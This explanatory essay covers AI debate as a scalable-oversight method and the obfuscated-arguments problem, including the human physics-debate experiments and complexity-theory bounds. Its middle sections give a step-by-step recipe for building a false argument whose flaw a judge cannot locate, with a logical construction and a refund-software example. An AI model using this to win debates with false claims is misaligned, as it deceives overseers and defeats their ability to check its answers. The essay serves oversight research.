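# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate: flaws too costly to find and flaws that cannot be expressed

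## Debate between AI systems and the idea of shared concepts

Debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge who sees only part of the argument picks the winner. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped it would teach systems to answer honestly, even on questions the judge could not settle alone.

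Developers teach AI systems how to behave partly by asking people to rate outputs, then training the systems towards what the raters prefer. This depends on the raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of early debate experiments at OpenAI, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying for answers according to how good they look to a layperson. The physicist would have an incentive to give lazy or wrong answers that look fine, as would an AI system that knew more physics than its raters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's term for the general problem, "scalable oversight", which means giving accurate feedback to a system when the human judges have limited skill and time.

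Debate relies on the fact that a flaw is often much easier to recognise than to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second system points to a few faulty lines, a lawyer can quickly see whether the complaint is right. The second system might also be mistaken or lying, so its criticism must be criticised in turn, and so on. Irving and his co-authors present debate as the natural limit of this process, in which the systems keep attacking each other's arguments until the judge has enough information to decide.

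Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner. Because human time is limited, a model that imitates human verdicts can judge most of the training debates. After training, the system can answer questions without debating. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side was competent and raised the objections that mattered.

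The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

### From a top claim to a single leaf

Suppose an AI system has written 2,000 lines of refund software for an online shop, and the owner asks whether the program can ever pay a customer back more than the customer spent. One debater, Alice, says it cannot, and the other, Bob, says it can. The judge reads code well enough but has only ten minutes.

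Alice opens with a decomposition, a set of subclaims that together imply her answer:

1. Every refund goes through one particular function.
2. That function refuses any amount above the customer's remaining balance.
3. The remaining balance is always correct.

Bob lets claims 1 and 2 stand and contests claim 3. Alice splits claim 3 into three smaller claims: the balance starts at the amount paid, every refund lowers it by the amount refunded, and nothing else changes it. Bob contests the claim that every refund lowers the balance. Alice answers that line 212 does the subtraction and runs on every refund. Bob says it does not run when the shop refunds in store credit.

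"Line 212 runs on every refund" cannot be split further, so it is a leaf, a subclaim at the end of a decomposition, which the judge decides directly. After reading perhaps a dozen of the 2,000 lines, the judge sees that line 212 is inside a block that applies only to card refunds, and rules for Bob. A customer could therefore take store credit for the same order twice.

Alice's answer depended on every subclaim, so one false subclaim was enough to refute it and nobody had to examine the others. *AI safety via debate* contrasts this with competitive debating between people, where a speaker loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Because one flaw settles the AI debate, a short exchange can stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. If Alice had been right, every leaf Bob could have steered towards would have been sound. A sound leaf is therefore evidence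 for the whole tree, provided that a capable opponent chose it.

The provision matters because at each split Bob had to know which branch contained the fault. He did the searching in this story, which left the judge very little work.

The 2018 paper also tested a miniature version of the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random from the pen stroke, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image revealed three pixels each. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance. The honest player won against all nine possible false digits on 88.9% of the images. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% with debate. These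 results are decent evidence that debate can pick out the few facts a weak judge needs. But the judge in this experiment lacked only information, since it already had the ten digits as categories and the pixels needed no explanation.

### What the complexity result proves

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class contains the one before it, and most theorists believe that each is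 strictly larger.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and ask what it can decide with help. Working alone on a question *q*, it can decide the problems in P. If one system may hand it a piece of evidence *x*, it can decide those in NP, since it only has to check *x*. Now add an opponent. Alice picks *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and Alice has a winning move exactly when there is some *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts. Further turns add further layers, and a debate of polynomial length corresponds to a formula of the form

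∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … *H*(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where ∃ ("there is") marks Alice's moves and ∀ ("for every") marks Bob's. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a formula like this. It follows that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which the correct answer wins, so long as both debaters play optimally. The debaters may have unlimited computing power. The judge needs hardly any.

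Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do compared with the debaters. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2³⁰⁰. Alice announces a total and a count for the lower half of the range, and the count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob names a false one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob names a false quarter, and after 300 rounds they reach a single number, which Alice has in effect declared prime or not prime. The judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract, tests whether that number is prime.

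But to name the false half, Bob needs to know its true count. The best algorithm the paper cites for counting primes would take roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps at this size, more than any computer will ever perform. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a debater who can compute anything. The paper itself describes its complexity arguments as "analogies only". They show that the judge's weakness need not limit what debate can establish, but they leave open whether a debater of realistic power could play Bob's part.

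Later work suggests that the judge's share of the work is even smaller. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits the judge has to read. In their scheme, Alice writes out the value at every gate of a circuit (a computation laid out as a network of elementary logical operations), and Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, which takes log₂(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. They also prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Their debaters also have unlimited computing power, so the result does not measure how much work Bob must do to find the faulty gate.

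### Small steps, and the words to state them in

The theorem applies to circuits, which are already divided into gates. Most questions that people care about are not divided up in advance, so extending the theorem to them requires a further assumption, the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people can answer hard questions through many small steps, each of which a person understands.

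The name comes from the research organisation Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. There are some questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. You could plainly do more if, during that time, you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each of which also had 15 minutes but worked so fast that its answer came back at once. If every copy can also delegate to 100 others, there are 10,000 helpers two levels down and a million three levels down, none of whom needs to understand the whole task. Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach however far the delegation went.

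A related training method, amplification, teaches a system to imitate this sort of delegation, in which the answers to subquestions are combined into an answer to the original question. Debate uses the same kind of tree but follows only one path through it. *AI safety via debate* notes that debate matches the definition of PSPACE by games of polynomial length, while amplification matches the equivalent definition by recursion of polynomial depth. Not everyone accepts factored cognition as the right foundation for debate. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay whose writer doubts that delegation to copies is a good standard for answers, says there is a separate argument for debate.

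The mainstream version depends on whether the honest side has a human-checkable argument, one in which a human judge can assess every step, however many there are. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano recall once hoping that debate could verify anything that has such an argument, even one far too long for anyone to read. They also thought it plausible that much of what a model knows, though not necessarily all of it, would have one. In the interview with Filan, Barnes singled out knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all the training data I've seen", which debate extracts badly if at all, because checking it would mean going back through the data.

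A step can also be small and still mean nothing to the judge. "Line 212 runs on every refund" works as a leaf because the judge knows what a line of code and a refund are. *AI safety via debate* considers a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. Someone who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. So the judge doesn't need to understand a concept as long as the debaters use it according to explicit rules. But the paper also acknowledges that human reasoning constantly relies on complex concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. For a large share of interesting questions,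 then, there are no such rules, and the judge does need to understand the concept.

Debate relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that humans and capable AI systems will largely come to share certain concepts because of how the world is structured. The standard example is a gas, whose effect on its surroundings can be predicted from its temperature, pressure and volume, with almost no information about the position of any particular molecule. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems can likewise be described by a short summary that contains nearly everything relevant to their effects at a distance. It also holds that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones because they are useful for prediction. This is an empirical conjecture, which supporters have tried to make precise with a mathematical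 construct called a natural latent. Sceptics doubt that it applies as well to concepts like justice as it does to concepts like trees.

If the hypothesis is true, a system that knows far more than its judge will still do much of its thinking in concepts the judge already has, and an honest debater can put what it knows into a leaf. If the hypothesis is false, the system may have a different ontology, or set of concepts for representing the world, and some of what it knows may be impossible to translate into the judge's concepts. Shah and colleagues expect that some of an AI system's reasons may be hard to put into words, because they rest on statistical patterns in a huge dataset or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language.

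This is pressing because honest debaters cannot always find the flaw. In debates between people in 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where. In the refund program example, Bob might be sure that the program overpays but be unable to name the faulty line. The fault may appear only under one combination of discount, currency and delivery date among many billions, and he would have to try them all, even though the judge understands the terms in every line. Or his confidence may come from a resemblance to faulty programs he saw in training, a pattern for which no programmer has a word, so he could not put it in any leaf. In both cases the judge sees a debater who insists there is a flaw and cannot show it, so the judge cannot tell whether the obstacle is the length of the search or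 the lack of a shared concept.

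## How an argument with an untraceable flaw is built

The evidence for this problem comes from games between people. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI began running debates in which people who knew physics stood in for the AI systems and people who knew little physics acted as judges. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the ice turns into exactly that much water, since the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.)

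One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer in any way that might work. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the transcript. It had first planned to show transcripts to many crowd workers and look for a statistical improvement over simpler methods. But a modest average improvement would not have shown that honesty has a systematic advantage over skilled lying, which the team thought debate needed.

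The team also chose its questions carefully. One about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody could convincingly explain why. Nobody expected debate to work when a debater's only reason for an answer was having seen it happen. The best questions were ones the debaters understood deeply and attentive judges still got wrong, so the experiments gave debate a reasonably fair chance.

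Barnes and Christiano, who continued the work through 2020, hired judges through an online platform and at first got poor judgements, apparently because people weren't paying attention or reasoned badly. They then accepted only applicants who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could reason well but didn't know the subject. In August 2020, Barnes advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. At that stage, judges had five minutes to rule on the last round.

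### Rules against evasion and double meanings

Free-form debates went badly, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. The judge struggled to track which objections still needed an answer, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

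The team therefore imposed a structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to the other's claims. The debate continued on one contested objection, and whoever won the final, narrowest round won the debate. Later, to stop a dishonest debater from endlessly returning to the same pointless question, Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can recover those points by exposing it, but a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument has no mistake to expose and keeps losing points.

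Narrowing the debate to one claim allowed a different trick. A debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the opponent, who had to pick one claim to contest, would find nothing wrong with any of them. The remedy was to add to every round the question of which answer was better given all the claims, so that the honest debater could contest the false impression directly.

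Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air inside it, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, which displace as much water as before, or only the ice, which displaces more. The debater could claim to have meant only the ice if the opponent denied that the displacement had increased, and the ice and the air together if the opponent denied that the water would spill. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters didn't reliably work.

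The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater contests the step from displacement to spilling; if it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater contests the claim that displacement increased. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the human debaters either went back and replayed the debate after a surprising answer or called in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. In the complexity-theory model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have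 proofs that may be exponentially long.

Debaters also needed a fair way to express doubt. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever figure is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The dishonest debater then outscores the honest one by about 0.02 points each of the 98 times the claim is true, but falls short by about 5.3 points each of the two times it is false. They also let debaters make one answer conditional on another. An honest debater who knows that claims A and B cannot both be true, but doesn't know which is false, can put A at 50% and put B at 0% if A is true. The debater can then state precisely that there is a flaw, but this doesn't help anyone find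 it.

### What the rules did not fix

The remaining problem had already appeared in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, with Barnes playing both sides. She was confident that, friction aside, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt further, because Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster) seemed to imply that the water in it was at higher pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was wrong. Since she was playing both sides, the honest debater can't have failed by knowing less than the opponent.

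A judge might well have preferred the perpetual-motion argument, which is short and convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this preference, because a debate hasn't helped a judge who still has to weigh two large arguments against each other in an unfamiliar subject.

By the end of 2020 Barnes and Christiano had written out dishonest arguments of this sort as trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The only way they could see to find the flaw in any of them was to check every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They note that researchers already knew, in theory, that honest play could require an impossible amount of computation. They added the finding that people arguing in ordinary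 language could often cause this on purpose.

Barnes and Christiano's findings are qualitative. They don't report how many debates the dishonest side won this way, or how many experts looked for a flaw and failed. When a reader asked whether they had tried the arguments on other experts, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect, and that it had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. Later descriptions are firmer. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, and infer that debates are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The 2020 work is good evidence that such arguments exist outside mathematics and that people with a few months' practice can write them, but it gives much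 less evidence about how often the arguments would beat a determined honest opponent.

### The recipe

Barnes and Christiano describe a general procedure for building an obfuscated argument, meaning a decomposition of a false claim with a flaw that neither debater can locate at reasonable cost:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be true or false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
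3. Make sure that the subclaim would help your case if you could assume it, even if it is in fact false, and that an honest debater might say something like it.
4. Assert the subclaim, and assert that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this for whichever assertion your opponent contests.

The 50% in step 2 defeats the opponent by forcing them to guess what to contest. If your answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply your answer. The opponent would contest the subclaim if it were obviously false, and the implication if the subclaim were obviously true. After many repetitions, either you have reached a true claim, which you can defend honestly, or you have collected false claims that you can now assume in the debate, and almost anything follows from those.

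Suppose the shop's refund program overpays on just one combination of discount, currency and delivery date, and half of all combinations are in euros. Alice, who defends the program, says that it never overpays on orders in euros. This is certainly true if the program is sound and 50% likely to be true if it isn't. It sounds like something an honest tester would say, and together with the same claim about all other currencies, it would establish her answer. Bob knows that one of the two claims is false but not which. Whichever he contests, Alice splits it again, by delivery date and then by discount. She can do this without knowing where the fault is, or even whether there is one.

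### The same construction in logic

In formal logic it is possible to count the flaws exactly. Write X ⇒ Y for "X implies Y", which logicians treat as false only when X is true and Y is false. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F, and picks some unrelated proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. The argument for F is then:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

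If both were true, F would follow. To defend (1), the debater picks another 50% proposition, B, and asserts:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), the debater picks a third, C, and asserts:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose first that A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each ends in A and an implication with a true conclusion is always true. Claim (2), A ⇒ F, is false, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one, and (2.2) is true because it starts from a false statement. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, for the same reasons.

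Now suppose that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), because both end in A ⇒ F. If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

So exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case, and if A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. The pattern continues to any depth. Any claim P can be split into X ⇒ P and (X ⇒ P) ⇒ P, where X is any proposition. If P is false, the first half is false when X is true and the second half is false when X is false, so exactly one half is false. If P is true, both halves are true. The two halves together always imply P, so the opponent can never object to the split itself.

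People don't argue about icebergs this way, and the leaves soon become too long for a human judge to rule on. The longest formula has five letters at the second level and 1,535 at the tenth. The example proves that a single flaw can remain through any number of valid splits without becoming easier to find, but not that physics, or any other subject, has enough plausible 50% subclaims to do the same in sentences a judge can read. The only support for that in the 2020 work is the set of physics trees.

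### Counting the leaves

Each new level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one leaf is false. At a depth of 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. If the debate ends at a random leaf, the judge sees the flaw with probability 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 973 leaves, or 95% of them.

The dishonest debater needs far less effort, because it has to invent only one proposition for each of the ten levels on the path that the debate follows. If debaters were trained on arguments like this, the dishonest one would receive the reward 1,023 times out of 1,024.

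This assumes that the honest debater has no information about which branch contains the flaw. Some knowledge helps, but less than one might expect, because the debater has to choose correctly at every level. A debater who picks the right branch 70% of the time reaches the flaw in only 2.8% of debates of depth 10, and one who picks it 90% of the time reaches it in about 35%. A debater who could settle every proposition on the path would always reach the false leaf. The construction therefore works only if the dishonest debater keeps finding subclaims that the opponent cannot judge, and the opponent in AI debate would normally be a copy of the same system.

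Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a judge can't do much better than checking leaves at random, even with an honest helper, a view of the whole tree, and freedom to choose each check based on earlier results. They measured the judge's advantage, which is the chance of accepting a sound tree minus the chance of accepting a flawed one. Where every claim has two subclaims that must both hold, there is always some flawed tree of depth *d* against which *m* checks give an advantage of at most *m*/2ᵈ. At depth 10 that is *m*/1,024, so a judge who wants to be wrong no more than 5% of the time needs at least 922 checks. The proof requires every leaf to contain a different question, and it treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect.

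The number of flaws matters as much as the number of leaves. Barnes and colleagues show this with a counting problem. Suppose two debaters know how many primes there are in a large range. They can count exactly only in small ranges, and they have a decent rule of thumb for ranges in between. The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by eight and, for each half of the range, adds four to the rule-of-thumb estimate. The honest debater has only the same rule of thumb, so neither half looks worse and they have to guess which one contains the error to pursue. At the next split the excess in each piece is about two, then about one, and after that most of the pieces are probably right. The whole tree contains about eight errors, and each guess eliminates half of those that remain. Since three halvings reduce eight errors to one, a debate with many more than three splits will probably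 lead the honest debater to a correct count.

By contrast, random checks work well on an argument that fails only if many of its steps fail. Suppose the conclusion is in danger only when at least 10% of the leaves are false. If it is in danger, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting a false leaf, however large the tree. This is why Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted with small arguments and with arguments that stay correct unless they contain many flaws. They think many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

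### An honest argument of the same size

A judge could defend against obfuscated arguments by rejecting any long argument that depends on every one of its steps, but this would also rule out many honest arguments, which often have the same structure. For example, if a very careful honest debater supports a true conclusion with 1,024 steps and has an independent 0.1% chance of making a mistake in each, the chance that all the steps are correct is 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%. The honest argument contains 1.02 errors on average, about as many as the obfuscated one, which contains exactly one.

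So the dishonest debater can claim that the honest argument contains a mistake they can't locate, just as the honest debater does with an obfuscated argument. In this example, the claim would be true nearly two-thirds of the time.

Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge, even if the honest argument has no flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge initially thinks it equally likely to have no flaw or one flaw. After ten random steps turn out to be correct, the probability that the argument has no flaw rises from 50% to 50.2%. After 100 steps, it is 52.6%. A judge who can check nearly all the steps doesn't need a debate, since, as Barnes and Christiano point out, the debaters could write out their proofs in full and a model trained to imitate a human could check every line.

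The researchers' own honest arguments were large. One tree already had around 30 nodes when less than half of it had been expanded. The biggest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement about physics, which the researchers thought was probably too demanding. Small doubts also add up, since thirty steps that each have an independent 4% chance of being wrong are all correct only about 29% of the time. Another honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The researchers expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around every force on the iceberg, including the slight buoyancy of ice in air.

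Barnes and Christiano describe the conditions under which the judge cannot tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. The obfuscated argument must contain a few flawed steps that are enough to break it, it must be too large for a simple search to find them, and neither debater can know where they are. The honest argument must be similarly large and as vulnerable to a few errors. The judge then sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the risk of an error is low enough to trust it, and another who says the risk is too high.

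A further condition is that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there had been one. This condition gives the honest debater the best chance of defeating the obfuscated argument. Sometimes the honest debater can convince the judge, for instance by explaining that a mistake in a short proof is far easier to find than the factors of an enormous number. In other cases the opponent would not have found the mistake, or the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or knows it only from long experience with similar problems and has no argument to give a layperson.

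### Can the judge go by suspicion?

Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument doesn't match how the debater came to believe the conclusion. But experts often reach conclusions by intuition and shortcuts, and to justify one to a layperson, they must either defend the intuition or write out a long argument they never used. The second sign is that the argument is long and needs every step to hold, which was also true of the honest trees.

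There is still a case for distrusting fragile arguments as a matter of policy. Li and colleagues argue that when each step rests on fuzzy human judgement, people should be very suspicious of any argument that one wrong piece of evidence can overturn. This policy would also reject some true conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in their own protocol, which cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones and has to reject both. How much this matters depends on how many important truths also have a sturdier argument. Nobody measured this in the 2020 experiments, and the honest debaters there may not have looked hard enough for sturdier arguments.

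A reader suggested to Barnes and Christiano that an honest debater who thinks the opponent's argument has this kind of hidden flaw could debate that question instead. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that the judge would need to see why the argument was suspicious. An expert's reasons may come down to having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. Barnes gave Filan an example in which one debater says a problem is easier to get right by considering energy, the other says it is easier by considering forces, and each appeals to having tried many problems. Barnes thought she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looked like, and most judges of an advanced AI system would be in that position.

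This answer shows that a debate about suspicion can fail, but not that it usually would. A dishonest debater can claim that an honest argument contains a hidden flaw, so the accusation alone proves nothing. It could still be some evidence if experts can detect obfuscation better than chance and judges can learn which experts to trust. One could test the experts' ability by mixing honest and obfuscated argument trees and asking physicists who had written neither to sort them. Barnes and Christiano said they would be excited to see experiments on whether other experts can find the flaws, and added that people may not be naturally good at a strategy that AI systems could learn.

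Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in terms the judge understands before the debate begins, and then quote from each other's text. An honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported sentence in the opponent's text. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But the method works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

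## The computational explanation: flaws in plain terms that cost too much to find

In the physics debates, an honest debater who couldn't find the flaw may have lacked either time or a concept that would have made the flaw obvious. Arithmetic separates the two possibilities because everyone involved understands division. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. This 617-digit number (2,048 digits in binary) comes from a list of factoring challenges and is the product of two large primes that nobody has made public.

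A computer can show that RSA-2048 is composite, meaning not prime, without finding either factor. The simplest test uses a theorem of Fermat's, which says that if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines this test to catch the rare composites that pass it. For a number as long as RSA-2048, Miller-Rabin takes about two thousand squarings, each followed by a division, and a laptop finishes in well under a second.

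Now suppose Alice has to defend the false answer that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a divisor no larger than its square root, so she makes two claims about some number *X*:

1. No whole number from 2 to *X* divides RSA-2048.
2. No whole number from *X* + 1 to the square root of RSA-2048 divides it.

Together these claims imply that the number is prime, and anyone who has learned long division understands them. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that one of them is false. Alice puts *X* in the middle of the range where the smaller prime factor could lie, because the two factors are about equally long and Bob would see at once that a low range contains neither. Whichever claim Bob contests, Alice only has to write down the midpoint of that interval to split it in half and make two new claims. After about a thousand rounds they reach a single number, and the judge does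 one long division. If Bob guessed wrong even once, the division leaves a remainder and Alice wins.

To do better than guess, Bob would need a quick way to tell which of the two claims was false. He could then apply it a thousand times in private, halving the interval each time, and find the factor. So identifying the false claim is as hard as factoring the number, to within a thousandfold difference in work. Splitting the range into more intervals doesn't help him either. With a thousand intervals at each step, the debate lasts only about a hundred rounds, but his chance of guessing correctly in each round is one in a thousand.

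Bob could win the debate by naming a prime factor of RSA-2048. The judge would understand the claim and could check it in minutes, but Bob doesn't know a factor. Shared concepts are therefore not enough to make debate work. Alice would still win even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true of every concept in the dispute.

### Factoring in late 2026

The example assumes that factoring is slow, which nobody has proved. People believe it because decades of attempts to factor quickly have failed, though in 2026 AI gave them some reasons to reexamine that belief.

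The practical record on factoring is reassuring. In September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number and the largest from the challenge list that anyone has publicly factored. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), AI coding agents helped speed up the software, but the mathematical method was the established general number field sieve. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. RSA-2048 would need something like a hundred billion times as much work, by the usual formula for that method's running time.

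On 25 November Google published a proof by Cogentic, a system of AI agents built on Gemini 4, that improves an upper bound on factoring time proved in 1992. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), mathematicians already expected the number field sieve to run about this fast, but could prove it only by relying on unproven assumptions. The new bound is still far from polynomial. Its exponent contains a constant of 105 where the old bound has 1, so it improves on the old bound only for numbers with trillions of digits.

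The December news is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the systems or publish the methods, but they said that the new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Those standards are replacing RSA, among other systems, so RSA may be affected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written in a blog comment on 24 November that he had heard many rumours of a lab having a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, though he didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

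Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer, but there is less reason than a year ago to be confident that none exists. A fast algorithm would invalidate this example but not the argument, which needs only a problem where it is easy to prove that something exists and hard to find it. Hash functions provide another example. A function that shortens every file to 256 binary digits must give at least two files the same result, because there are more files than results. If the function is well designed, finding such a pair should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Alice could claim that no two files give the same result, divide the possible pairs into groups, and make the same claim about each group.

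### From PSPACE to MA

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have that, but they hoped a trained system would hold compact representations of arguments that would be exponentially long in human terms, and could unpack just the disputed parts during a debate. Obfuscated arguments led them to call this hope overly optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same resources. For debaters limited to polynomial time, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA.

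MA stands for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, whom Arthur has no reason to trust, hands over a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins as he does so. A problem is in MA if two things hold:

- When the answer is yes, some proof makes Arthur accept with probability above 2/3.
- When the answer is no, every proof makes Arthur accept with probability below 1/3.

MA is NP with a checker that can use randomness. It contains roughly the conclusions whose arguments the debater could write out in full.

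Debate can't settle the number of primes below 2³⁰⁰, for example, because a realistic Bob can't tell which half of the range has the false count, and nobody knows a proof of the exact count that is short enough to write down.

Debate can still establish that RSA-2048 is composite when its power is reduced to MA, because a record of the fast test is a complete proof of a few thousand lines. Bob had a good argument, and lost only because the rules made him search through Alice's. This suggests changing the rules so that whoever makes a claim has to write out the whole argument for it.

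### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out a protocol of this kind. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. They treat human judgement as an oracle. The debaters, having learned a great deal about people in training, predict its answers, while the judge can consult real people at a cost. In its simplest form the protocol has three steps:

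1. Alice writes out every step of her computation, including a predicted human answer wherever the instructions call for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge examines that step alone, putting at most one question to a person.

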